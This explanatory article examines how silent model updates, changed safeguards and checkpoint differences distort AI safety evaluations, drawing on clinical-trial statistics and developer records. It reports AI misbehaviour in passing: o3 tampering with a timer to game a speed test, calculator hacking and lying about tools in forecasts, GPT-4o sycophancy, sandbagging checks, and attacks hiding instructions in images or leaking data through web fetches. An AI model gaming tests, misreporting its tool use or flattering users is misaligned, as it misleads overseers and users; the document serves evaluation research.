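In a survival trial, some control patients who enrolled before a drug joined are still under observation afterwards. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Borrowing Concurrent Information from Non-Concurrent Control to Enhance Statistical Efficiency*, suggest counting only the data these patients provide after the drug joins. In a simulated example, using the concurrent controls alone gave a hazard ratio (the death rate on the drug divided by the rate on control) of 0.755, just short of statistical significance. Adding the later data from earlier patients gave 0.744, which was significant. But Liu and colleagues had built the simulation so that both sets of controls faced the same risk after the drug joined. The method also has no obvious counterpart in tests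 of single answers, because a model's answer provides no further data after it is given, as a patient under observation does.

Regulators are mostly sceptical of non-concurrent controls. Hofner and Pétavy (2018), statisticians at a German regulator and the European Medicines Agency, advised that any shared control group should consist of concurrent patients who would have been eligible for the drug. The FDA's guidance on Covid-19 trials clearly advised against non-concurrent controls because the disease and its treatment were changing fast. An FDA (2023) notice withdrew that guidance and announced draft general guidance, which the agency revised in June 2026.

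The revised draft leaves a narrow opening. FDA says that sponsors may be able to justify other controls in "rare circumstances", and mentions early exploratory trials and rare diseases as settings where the extra precision could matter more. They should explain:

- why concurrent controls alone are not feasible
- how likely it is that something changed over time
- how many old controls they want to use, and how long before the new drug those patients enrolled
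- which statistical correction they plan to make and what it assumes

Sponsors should also agree with FDA before the trial starts on whether to use earlier control patients. Otherwise, a company that saw its concurrent control patients do unexpectedly well could look for earlier ones who did worse. FDA warns, citing Lee and Wason, that earlier controls can bias the result even when the analysis tries to adjust for trends over time.

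European guidance has moved more slowly. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) put its *Concept paper on platform trials* (2022) out for consultation, then planned a fuller paper, with a draft due in March 2024. EMA slides list non-concurrent controls and changes to the control arm among the fuller paper's topics, with a warning that it might take longer than expected. The agency's web page on platform trials still describes the paper as needed. Bofill Roig and colleagues reviewed 37 European, American and international guidelines and found that 30 included concerns that outside controls might not be comparable, while 12 accepted them for rare diseases.

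The argument for old controls is weaker in AI testing than in medicine. An evaluator doesn't have to withhold treatment from anyone to get a new control result, and another thousand requests are usually much cheaper than another thousand patients. The main obstacle is that the evaluator can run a concurrent control only if the developer still offers the model without the safeguard.

### Trials that change their control on purpose

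Long medical trials often have to replace the control treatment, because doctors cannot keep giving patients an outdated therapy just to keep the baseline stable. STAMPEDE, a British platform trial in prostate cancer, set out to compare ten treatments with standard care over about 20 years. It updated its standard of care five times, according to *Practical guidance for running late-phase platform protocols for clinical trials* (Love, Cafferty and colleagues, 2022). Evidence from another trial prompted one update, a result from STAMPEDE itself prompted another, and a combination of the two prompted the other three. Two of the five updates applied only to some patients.

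STAMPEDE judges each treatment against the standard of care in force when the patient joined. This keeps every comparison concurrent, but if a treatment recruits across an update, its estimate is still an average over two standards, as it was for the filter. The average age of new participants also rose after the original chemotherapy arms finished recruiting, because some hospitals had been less keen to enter older people when they might be assigned chemotherapy. The trial had no age limit in either period. Love and colleagues suggest treating results from different periods of a platform trial as if they came from separate trials.

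RECOVERY, which tested treatments for people in hospital with Covid-19, began without any established treatment to compare against. The control changed once the trial found that dexamethasone, a steroid, reduced deaths. The remaining treatments were still compared with the control, but the comparison now tested whether they added anything to a more effective baseline.

Lee, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical consideration when adding new arms to ongoing clinical trials*, discuss how to analyse data from before and after such a switch. One option is to divide the patients at the date of the change and report a separate effect for each control. Another is to broaden the question and compare the treatment with whatever the control arm contained while the treatment was being tested. For the filter, the first option gives −7 and −2, and the second gives −4.5. Either is legitimate if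 the researchers say which they have chosen, but it would be a mistake to report −4.5 as the effect against a single control.

If only the new control matters, the early patients on the treatment become the non-concurrent ones. An evaluator who compares the average of all the filtered results, 12.5%, with the new version's 14% gets an effect of −1.5 percentage points instead of −2.

The leaders of a trial have big advantages over an evaluator facing a silent change, because they decide on the switch, record the date and know what the new control is. FDA asks sponsors to get its agreement before they move a drug from the trial into the control arm, partly because they must work out how to combine the data from before and after the switch. A planned international guideline on adaptive designs, E20, covers only modifications planned in advance. Bretz, Rantell and Koch write in *Development of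 the ICH E20 guideline on adaptive designs in clinical trials* that after such a change, researchers need fresh assurance that the effect still refers to the same kind of patients treated under similar conditions.

### Keeping or discarding the earlier data

Greenstreet, Jaki and colleagues (2025) prove in *Design of platform trials with a change in the control treatment arm* that when a treatment from within a trial becomes the new control, discarding the earlier data often makes the trial more likely to detect a real difference. Discarding data normally has the opposite effect.

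In one trial design, several treatments start together and receive equal numbers of patients. At each planned analysis, the researchers score every treatment against the control. A treatment that scores above an upper boundary replaces the control, and the researchers drop any treatment that scores below a lower boundary. They then compare the remaining treatments with the new control, using data either from all patients since the start of the trial or only from those who enrolled after the switch.

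The first three theorems concern conditional power, the chance that a given remaining treatment goes on to beat the new control. Keeping the earlier data never increases it in any of these cases:

1. One stage of the trial is left, and the upper boundary is zero or higher.
2. Several stages are left, and the upper and lower boundaries are all zero or higher.
3. Several stages are left, the upper boundaries are zero or higher, and there are no lower boundaries.

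Theorems 4 and 5 extend the second and third cases to overall power, the chance that the trial identifies the best treatment at the first switch or later.

The first theorem holds because the new control had the best results so far when it took over, so every remaining treatment was level with it or behind it. Let A be a remaining treatment's total lead over the new control before the switch, which is zero or negative, and let B be its lead afterwards. To win on all the data, A + B has to be large compared with the random noise from all the patients. In that case B alone is at least as large, and it has less noise to overcome because it comes from fewer patients. So every treatment that would win with the earlier data would also win without it. Some treatments would win only without it, because including the earlier deficit would make their total lead too small.

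Greenstreet and colleagues illustrate the size of the difference with TAILoR, a trial of three doses of the drug telmisartan against a control for reducing insulin resistance in people with HIV. They assumed one interim analysis and 43 patients per group in each of two stages, or 344 in all. Keeping the earlier data could cut conditional power by more than 50 percentage points. The loss was greatest when the remaining dose outperformed the new control by about half a standard deviation. When the dose's advantage was much larger, conditional power was close to 100% with either method.

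Overall power differed much less, by at most 1.7%, because the best dose usually wins at the first switch and never has to overtake another. Discarding data also raised the chance of wrongly declaring a dose better than the new control, by up to 1.40%. The theorems have exceptions, since keeping the earlier data can help if some lower boundaries are negative or if treatments join at different times, and the proofs no longer apply if chance leaves the groups unequal in size. Unequal group sizes seem to matter little, since in one simulated example the earlier data rescued a treatment only 0.0006% of the time.

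The theorems don't support a general rule that researchers should discard all data from before a change of control, though that may often be good advice after a silent update. They depend on the new control having been chosen because it beat the same treatments it will now be compared with, which guarantees that the earlier data counts against those treatments. A developer doesn't choose a new model version because it beat the evaluator's safeguard in the evaluator's own test. The evaluator also has no earlier data on the new version, whereas the trial had included its new control all along.

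Keeping the old results biases the estimate for the filter in the opposite direction. The filter removed 7 points on the old version and removes 2 on the new one, so the old results make it look better than it now is. With a different update, they could make it look worse, and an evaluator who does not know what the developer changed cannot tell which to expect.

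## What developers change behind a model name

To split results at an update, an evaluator has to know when it happened and what changed. Developers state in their documentation what stays fixed under a model name, and they use change logs and incident reports to describe some of the changes they have made behind that name.

### What a name fixes

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each offer several kinds of name. In 2026 they made these commitments about them:

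| Developer | Kind of name | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Model ID, such as "claude-sonnet-4-6" | Weights and "configuration" stay fixed, but the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic may change |
| Anthropic | Alias for an older model | Follows the newest dated snapshot |
| OpenAI | Snapshot | Performance and behaviour stay consistent |
| OpenAI | "chat-latest" | Follows ChatGPT, with regular updates |
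| Google | Stable | "Usually" doesn't change |
| Google | Preview | At least two weeks' notice before deprecation |
| Google | Latest | Moves with each release, after two weeks' notice by email |
| Google | Experimental | No promise of stability, and the model may disappear |

Anthropic's wording is the most specific. The company says that a new version always gets a new ID, and it tells customers who notice odd behaviour under an old ID that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause. But it exempts so much of the served system, including classifiers, that "configuration" must mean something fairly narrow. The exemption for classifiers matters a lot to safety evaluators, because the purpose of classifiers is to change how harmful requests are handled.

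On its *GPT-6 Astra* page, for a model released in September 2026, OpenAI says that snapshots let users lock in a version "so that performance and behavior remain consistent". Taken literally, this promises more than Anthropic does, but OpenAI doesn't mention filters or serving software. In its prompting guide, OpenAI strongly recommends pinning applications to a dated snapshot such as "gpt-5.5-2026-04-23". Developers can't do this with GPT-6 Astra, because the only snapshot on its page, "gpt-6-astra", has no date.

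OpenAI also uses the word "snapshot" for names whose underlying model it changes. It calls "chat-latest" a snapshot in the changelog entries that announce a new model behind that name, most recently on 7 October and 24 November 2026. Its *Deprecations* page also lists "gpt-5.3-chat-latest" among model snapshots, although OpenAI had pointed that name at a newer model on 16 March, 13 days after introducing it. Evaluators therefore cannot rely on the label "snapshot" and have to check whether OpenAI has changed the model behind a particular name.

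Google qualifies its promise about stable models with the word "usually" and doesn't list the exceptions. But it is the only one of the three developers to promise a warning, two weeks ahead, before an alias switches to a new version. That is enough time to finish most tests, or to rerun the baseline while the old version is still available.

### When a name moves to another model

Google's current naming rules date from September 2025. In May of that year, Google angered developers by changing the model behind a dated name. Requests for "gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25" began to return answers from a newer model, "gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06". According to *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a post on Google's developer forum, Google had not announced the switch.

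One developer in the thread posted proof that his application had requested the March model and that the version field in the API's response listed the May one. Evaluators could have worked out when the switch took place only if they had saved complete responses, not just the text of the answers.

The poster also said that the team behind Aider, a public benchmark of coding ability, had found a mistake in the cost figures it had published for the March model but could not correct them because the model was no longer available to test. An evaluator in that position has lost the control condition, because nobody can add to the old results or check them.

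Some developers defended Google, pointing out that its terms allowed preview models to change without notice. The poster conceded this but argued that a date in a name implies a fixed version, as it did at other companies. Another developer wrote that he would have preferred the old name to stop working, because an error is obvious at once and a substitution can take hours to diagnose. He is surely right for anyone running a test, since an error stops the data collection, whereas a redirect lets it continue with the wrong model.

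Google replied formally after eight days, according to a note in the thread's title, but later redirected a second dated name. In *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, a paying customer complained that the May model's answers had got worse and now resembled those of the production version. The reply confirmed that requests for the May model now went to "gemini-2.5-pro" and referred the customer to the change log. This time the change was publicly recorded, though the customer had noticed the difference without the record. On Google's cloud platform, a request for a retired model now typically returns an error, according to the company's *Model versions*.

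OpenAI's best-known case was much shorter. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began rolling the update back on 28 April, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May. It had published a shorter explanation on 29 April, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

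Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality, though he admitted that the model flattered too much. But users did not have a detailed description of the changes. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* reports that OpenAI had previously said it did not yet have the research methods to track and communicate subtle changes in behaviour at scale. If so, even a prompt and honest change log might have given evaluators the date of the update but not the information they most needed about how the model's behaviour had changed.

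OpenAI may have changed the system prompt as well as the model. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted ChatGPT's system prompt during the episode and again after the rollback, and to have found differences. If he was right, a comparison of ChatGPT before and after the rollback would mix the effect of new instructions with the effect of a different model.

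The update probably did not affect the dated GPT-4o snapshots in the API. OpenAI describes it as a change to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the programmer Simon Willison (2025) notes that ChatGPT ran a custom version of the model, which had received five major updates since its launch. But the API also had an alias, "chatgpt-4o-latest", that followed the newest ChatGPT model. Anyone who tested through that alias in the last week of April probably got both the update and its reversal.

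OpenAI still updates models without renaming them. On 28 May 2026, it announced a new version of GPT-5.5 Instant for ChatGPT and the API, and kept the name.

### When the model stays and something around it changes

In August and September 2025, faults in Anthropic's serving system made some of Claude's answers worse while the model names stayed the same. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) summarises Anthropic's public post-mortem of the faults. Three bugs affected Claude Sonnet 4. One misrouted up to 16% of requests, and another inserted stray characters into the output. A change log would not have helped users at the time, because a developer cannot record a fault it has not yet noticed.

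A routing fault also produces a different pattern from an update. Instead of an old system followed by a new one, the evaluator gets a mixture of two systems on the same day. Suppose, with invented rates, that a model complies with 20% of harmful requests on the right servers and 30% on the wrong ones. With 16% of requests going astray, the measured rate is:

0.84 × 20 + 0.16 × 30 = 21.6%

A test of 1,000 requests has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the evaluator would be unlikely to notice the extra 1.6 points. A concurrent control helps if the fault affects both conditions equally. The fault might affect them unequally, for example if the router mishandles long requests and the safeguard under test is a long system prompt.

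OpenAI has twice fixed bugs in how its models handle images. On 13 March 2026 it fixed what it called a small bug in GPT-5.4's image encoder, the component that turns a picture into a form the model can process, and told users they did not need to do anything. On 25 September it fixed a bug that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it had released three days earlier. This time it recommended that customers who use images rerun their evaluations.

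That advice was better, and it applies to safety tests as well as tests of ability. A common attack hides a harmful instruction inside a picture. A model that reads pictures badly may fail to follow the instruction because it cannot read it, and so look safer than it will after its picture reading is repaired.

Changes to an agent's tools can alter safety results too. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* record that on 7 October 2026 the company restricted the web-fetching tool in Claude Managed Agents, its service for running AI agents. The tool now opens only web addresses that have already appeared in the session, for instance in a user's message or a search result, and not addresses that only Claude has written. This makes it harder for an attacker to trick an agent into putting private data into a web address and opening it, which would send the data to the site's owner. An evaluator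 who tested such attacks in September and again in November would probably find that a smaller share succeeded in November, although the model ID was the same.

Release notes sometimes appear after the changes they describe. In an entry dated 20 October, Anthropic says that its managed agents had been following customers' web-search settings since 6 October and their restrictions on search domains since 14 October. An evaluator who checked the release notes on 10 October would have found no mention of the change to web-search settings, which was already in force.

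On 3 November Anthropic recorded that text from three models it had already released, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, carries a watermark, a hidden pattern that lets software identify the text as Claude's. Such watermarks usually work by making some tokens slightly more likely during sampling. Sonnet 4.6 may omit the watermark when a request uses a non-default temperature. Evaluators often set the temperature to zero to make results repeatable, so they may be testing slightly different sampling logic from the one most customers use. There is no evidence that the watermark affects refusals, but Anthropic's promise about model IDs allows this kind of change.

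### Safeguards that choose the model

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. A user could therefore ask for one model and get an answer from another, depending on how a safety system classified the request.

Suppose that an evaluator measures how many hacking tasks the service will complete. In this invented example, the stronger model would complete 70% of them by itself and the weaker model 20%. The safeguard diverts 60% of the tasks, and the diverted tasks are no harder or easier than the rest. The measured score is:

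0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 70 = 40%

Customers then complain that the safeguard catches too much harmless work, and the developer retunes it so that it diverts only 30% of the tasks:

0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 70 = 55%

The score under one model name has risen by 15 points, although the developer has not changed the weights of either model. Someone who saw only the two scores could easily conclude that the model had become better at hacking. Both scores are correct as estimates of what a customer can get the service to do, but wrong as estimates of what the stronger model can do, because its own score was 70% throughout.

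Developers have reasons to retune safeguards often. On 24 September 2026 Anthropic resumed charging for some refusals that arrive before the model has produced any text, but only in three categories, including biology, all with few measured false positives (refusals of harmless requests). Such refusals remain free in other categories, which suggests that false positives are more common there and that Anthropic has more reason to adjust those safeguards. The API labels these refusals by category, so an evaluator can at least count each category separately and check for sudden increases.

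GPT-6 Astra has a safeguard that monitors an agent for signs of misalignment while the agent is working. OpenAI says the monitor can raise an alert or stop the conversation for review. It covers supported requests to the Responses API, one of the two main interfaces for sending text to the model, so a test through the other interface may run without the monitor.

Neither company promises to keep such safeguards constant. Such a promise would be hard to defend, since a developer that discovers a new way around its safeguards should not wait for somebody's evaluation to end before blocking it for customers.

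### From the safety report to the served model

Safety reports would be easier to use if readers could tell which served system they describe. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, examined the public documentation of 13 providers (seven developers and six hosting companies). None provided a complete chain of custody, a documented link from the system tested to the system customers use. The paper found that providers do not consistently identify the exact version evaluated, show customers a version identifier in the API, or explain when a change in behaviour leads to new tests or narrows an earlier safety claim.

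The paper also describes four small probes of working systems. They covered:

- answers that redirect a user for safety reasons without refusing
- differences between endpoints that serve the model DeepSeek V3
- differences between languages within a single deployment
- repeated queries over 30 days, with settings meant to remove randomness

Behaviour could vary in all four respects, but only the 30-day probe concerns change over time. A system that never changed could still behave differently in Hindi and English, so the language and endpoint probes are better evidence about external validity than about change. The paper acknowledges that none of the variations can be cleanly attributed to a cause, because no public information links the served system to a particular tested version.

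A version field in the response was enough to expose Google's redirect in 2025, but matching fields do not show that two served systems are the same. *The name is not the model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares two routes to a Gemini model that reported the same version but gave different refusal results. On one route, about one refusal in ten cited a "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that was not in the prompt the tester had logged. The model may have invented the rule, or a hidden layer in the service may have added it. The comparison ran through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to other companies, so the routes could differ in more places than usual.

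A separate audit, *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), scored nine developers and seven hosting companies on what they disclose, using documentation, archived web pages and ordinary API access. The table lists some of the audit's criteria and how many of the nine developers met each one.

| Practice | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Put a version or date in API model names | 9 |
| Keep a public change log | 8 |
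| Publish safety results as numbers | 7 |
| Document a name that users can pin | 5 |
| Flag safety-relevant changes in the change log | 2 |
| Name the exact snapshot that a safety report tested | 1 |
| Let outsiders match an API response to the tested version | 0 |

Most of these developers publish serious safety evaluations, but readers cannot tell which version the results apply to. For example, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers can request a snapshot called "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but OpenAI does not say in the report whether it tested that version.

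Anthropic is the only developer that named a tested snapshot, and it gets only partial credit. It says it tested the final released version of Claude Opus 4.7, but some of its dangerous-capability scores are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

How much the zero in the last row matters depends on how far one trusts developers. Abraham and Bucknall withhold the point because a customer cannot verify that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind a response are the ones the developer tested. Someone who takes Anthropic's word could match the name in its report to the name in the API and be fairly confident about the weights, but would still know little about the classifiers. A low score shows only that outsiders could not find the relevant disclosure, not that the developer has made silent changes. One person did the scoring, and a co-author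 checked it against the evidence.

The link is weaker still for chatbots, which most people use instead of the API. Seven of the nine developers run one, and none discloses which dated snapshot is behind it at a given time. Hosting companies add further differences. Microsoft's Azure filters content by default when it serves OpenAI's models, but OpenAI's own API does not apply the same filter. A harmful-compliance rate measured on Azure therefore includes the filter's effect, and Microsoft can change the filter without OpenAI changing anything.

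## Model changes during evaluation campaigns

Outside evaluators often get a model before its release, while the developer is still training it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) starts from an assumption behind government testing, that the developer releases the same model the institute tested. The paper is about future models that keep learning from their users, but the assumption already fails in a milder way, because evaluators have often tested one version and the public has received another.

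### Which version the evaluators tested

US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British government institutes, said they had tested a pre-deployment version of OpenAI's o1 model and warned that an updated version might give different findings. METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems work on their own, received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 (a snapshot saved during training) a week before the model's release.

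Developers describe such tests in a system card, the safety report they publish with a model. In its card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI says that outside assessors received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, but in the section on METR it mentions only earlier checkpoints, which METR tested over 15 days. METR estimated that o3 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 50% reliability. OpenAI presents this as a result for o3, although strictly it applies to a version earlier than the released one.

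OpenAI also hired people to look for unsafe answers to requests containing images. These testers saw anonymous answers from several models side by side and picked the least safe, so the comparison with older models was concurrent. But OpenAI supplied several checkpoints of o3 during the exercise and grouped their results. As in the filter example, the rating for o3 is therefore an average over versions, weighted by how much each was tested.

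The UK AI Security Institute spent three working days testing an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6. The snapshot refused to help with AI safety research in 26% of interactions, compared with 60% for Claude Opus 4.5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, the institute later confirmed that its findings appeared to represent the final version too. This ties the findings to the released model more closely than METR's o3 result is tied to its released model, though Anthropic gives no separate figures for the final version of Opus 4.6.

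Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received one checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January. The model mentioned so often that it might be in a test that Apollo did not think it could learn much without substantial further experiments, so it gave no formal assessment. The change of checkpoint was not the reason for this decision.

### Taking the highest score

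Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 4.6, including "helpful-only" ones without safety training. Some did better on biological and chemical weapons tests, and others on hacking or autonomous work. Most results in the system card come from the final snapshot, but for many dangerous capabilities Anthropic reports the highest score from any snapshot.

That is a sensible precaution for a developer deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, but it makes a poor baseline for later comparisons. Suppose five snapshots would each get 50% on a very long test, and the developer gives each one 100 independent questions. Each score has a standard error of 5 points, and the highest of the five will average about 56%. If someone then adds a safeguard that has no effect and tests the model once, the score will appear to fall by about 6 points on average.

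Pooling snapshots causes a different problem when evaluators are looking for something rare. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's check for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Anthropic took 1,000 transcripts from a mixture of four snapshots (two partly trained, the final one and a helpful-only one) and found no explicit sandbagging. If the check would have caught every case, finding none in 1,000 suggests a rate below about 0.3%. But if the four snapshots contributed equally, only 250 transcripts came from the final model, and the limit for that model rises to about 1.2%.

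In September 2026, Anthropic released a single set of weights in two configurations, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted customers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair identifies the configuration behind each result. Because the weights are identical, an evaluator who tests both over the same period can use one as a concurrent control to measure the effect of the safeguards. Anthropic's outside evaluators still test "different iterations" of the model, some with safety training and some without.

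### The two versions of o3

OpenAI's o3 is an older case with an unusually large gap between the tested version and the released one. ARC Prize, a nonprofit, runs a puzzle benchmark called ARC-AGI-1. In December 2024, a preview of o3 scored 75.7% within the benchmark's $10,000 computing limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released version scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium.

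It would be easy to conclude that OpenAI had weakened the model between the two tests. But OpenAI confirmed several differences to ARC Prize:

- The released o3 was a different model, which OpenAI had tuned for chat and products.
- It could take in images, while the preview handled only text.
- It could not use as much computing on a question as the preview had.
- OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, but had not trained the released model on it directly.

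No one can tell from the scores how much each difference contributed. "Low" also referred to a computing budget in the December test but to a product setting in the April test. A test at the high setting might have been a closer match, but the released model answered only 37 of 100 puzzles at that setting, 82% of them correctly. Its score on all 100 could have been anywhere from about 30% to 93%, depending on the missing answers. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard, partly because the puzzles the model answered tended to be the easier ones.

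A similar gap appeared on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI said in December that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems in a test the company ran itself, but when Epoch tested the released model in April, it solved about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. Epoch suggests in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* that OpenAI may have used more computing, a better scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work) or a different set of problems (180 instead of 290).

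The change of model may not explain any of this second gap. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, pointed out that OpenAI's announcement had included two scores for o3, at most 10% and at least 25%. If the lower score came from conditions like Epoch's, the released model did about as well as the preview. OpenAI has since taken o3 out of production.

Epoch AI has also changed its test. In November 2025 it gave models ten times as many tokens because they were increasingly running out. It reran only a selection of recent, high-performing models, so some older ones still have scores from the smaller budget. Epoch numbers and dates each revision, so readers can at least see which scores come from the same version.

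### Replaying conversations through a new model

OpenAI has also tried to predict how a model will behave after release. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations with the existing model, removed identifying information and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The candidate model then wrote the next answer. An AI grader with fixed instructions checked the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and after the release the same grader checked real conversations with the new model.

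The study used about 1.3 million conversations from the GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively, but fixed those for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes.

People may ask a new model different things, so the team would have introduced drift by simply comparing one model's record with the next one's. Here the conversations and the grader stayed the same while the model changed. The table gives some results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 answers.

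| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast anticipated a threefold rise in lying about tools but greatly underestimated calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had searched the web. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of only about three.

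Over all 20 categories, the forecasts did no better than that assumption on the team's main statistical test (p = 0.66). They were more useful when behaviour changed a lot. Across the three forecast releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of a prohibited kind of content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, predicted it in 7.

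Williams and colleagues could also work out where the errors came from, because they later replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. This supplied a middle term like the missing 14% in the filter example:

forecast ÷ real rate = (replay of old conversations ÷ replay of new conversations) × (replay of new conversations ÷ real rate)

The first bracket measures the effect of changes in what people asked. The second measures differences between the test environment and the real service, since both use the same model and the same kind of conversation. The largest errors came mainly from the second. With a perfect copy of the real service, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was that its sampling software differed from the software used for customers. It has since replaced the sampling software.

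Replaying the old model through the same software helps to cancel such errors. The simulated rate of harassment was 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, which suggests almost no change. Comparing the simulated rate for GPT-5.4 with the real rate for GPT-5.2 would have suggested a fall of a third. The real rate rose by 13%.

Tools are harder to hold fixed because a web page or code repository may have changed since the original conversation. For about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used the company's coding agent, the team had another AI model imitate the tools. When asked to pick the real session from a pair, a model at first chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. That figure rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, after the team gave the imitating model the original session, the code as it stood at the time and other aids.

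The real service also kept changing after each release. Williams and colleagues found that for a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. They warn that updates to the system prompt, other adjustments and changes in what people asked may have contributed. Some of the variation is probably chance, because at 5 cases per 100,000, a sample of 200,000 conversations over seven weeks contains only about ten cases, or one or two a week.

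The study's own methods changed partway through, which the team disclosed. The team registered forecasts in March 2026, improved its software after GPT-5.4 came out, and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, it found a mistake in its version of the usual tests. Correcting the mistake reduced the replay's advantage from 8 of 9 categories to 6, and the team says the corrected result should not count as confirmation.

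Outsiders cannot access ChatGPT's logs, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. No developer can change WildChat, but it becomes less like current use every year.

### Trials with human participants

Experiments with human participants can last for weeks or months, and AI developers release new models in the meantime. METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a trial in which 16 programmers did 246 tasks on software they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. They took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI. They mainly used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic released the second in late February,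 around the start of the study. The change was public, but the 19% is still an average over both models.

Each programmer worked with and without AI over the same months, so the control was concurrent. A ban on AI also kept new models out of the control condition. But in February 2026 METR reported that in a follow-up study, more programmers were refusing to take part or holding back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. The rule for the control condition hadn't changed, but the remaining tasks were less typical of the programmers' work.

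*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared novices who had AI models and the internet with novices who had only the internet. The 153 participants attempted laboratory tasks related to making viruses between June and August 2025. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the control group completed the core tasks, a difference that was not significant. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August, so anyone relying on ChatGPT's default model that month would have been moved to a new model.

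The internet is also an unstable baseline. Search engines now put AI-written answers above their links, so the control group receives a weak form of the treatment unless researchers block those answers. If a search company improved its answers during a trial, the measured benefit of AI would shrink even if the treatment group's models stayed the same.

### Announced and silent changes

Developers disclosed the checkpoints described above, though often only at release and in terms as vague as "early checkpoint". None of these system cards, evaluators' reports or trials records a silent change that altered the result of a safety evaluation campaign. OpenAI comes closest by mentioning system-prompt updates during its GPT-5 deployments, but it does not link any update to a specific change in behaviour.

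Campaigns of this size could easily miss a silent change. In one of METR's tests, o3 had to speed up a piece of code, and in 5 of 24 attempts (21%) it tampered with the timer instead. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 42%. If an update had doubled the rate and METR had then seen 10 cases in another 24 attempts, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

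## Monitoring studies that detect changes from outside

Evaluators can check for unannounced changes to an endpoint (one model as served by one company) by sending it the same request every hour and comparing the replies. This is difficult because the replies vary even when nobody has changed anything.

### Why identical requests get different answers

Some of the variation comes from sampling, but answers can vary even at temperature zero, where sampling should add no randomness. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He and others at the AI company Thinking Machines, reports 80 different answers from 1,000 runs of one prompt at that setting.

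The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the result. For example, a computer may calculate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. *LLM-42* (2026) explains why the order differs from one request to the next. A server groups requests that arrive together into a batch, and the chips divide up the additions according to the size of the batch. The numbers behind one person's answer therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which is enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. He's team rewrote the software so that the order no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were the same.

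Other users' requests can also affect how a model processes a prompt. Many large models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts, and *DiFR* (2025) notes that the choice of experts can depend on which other requests are in the batch.

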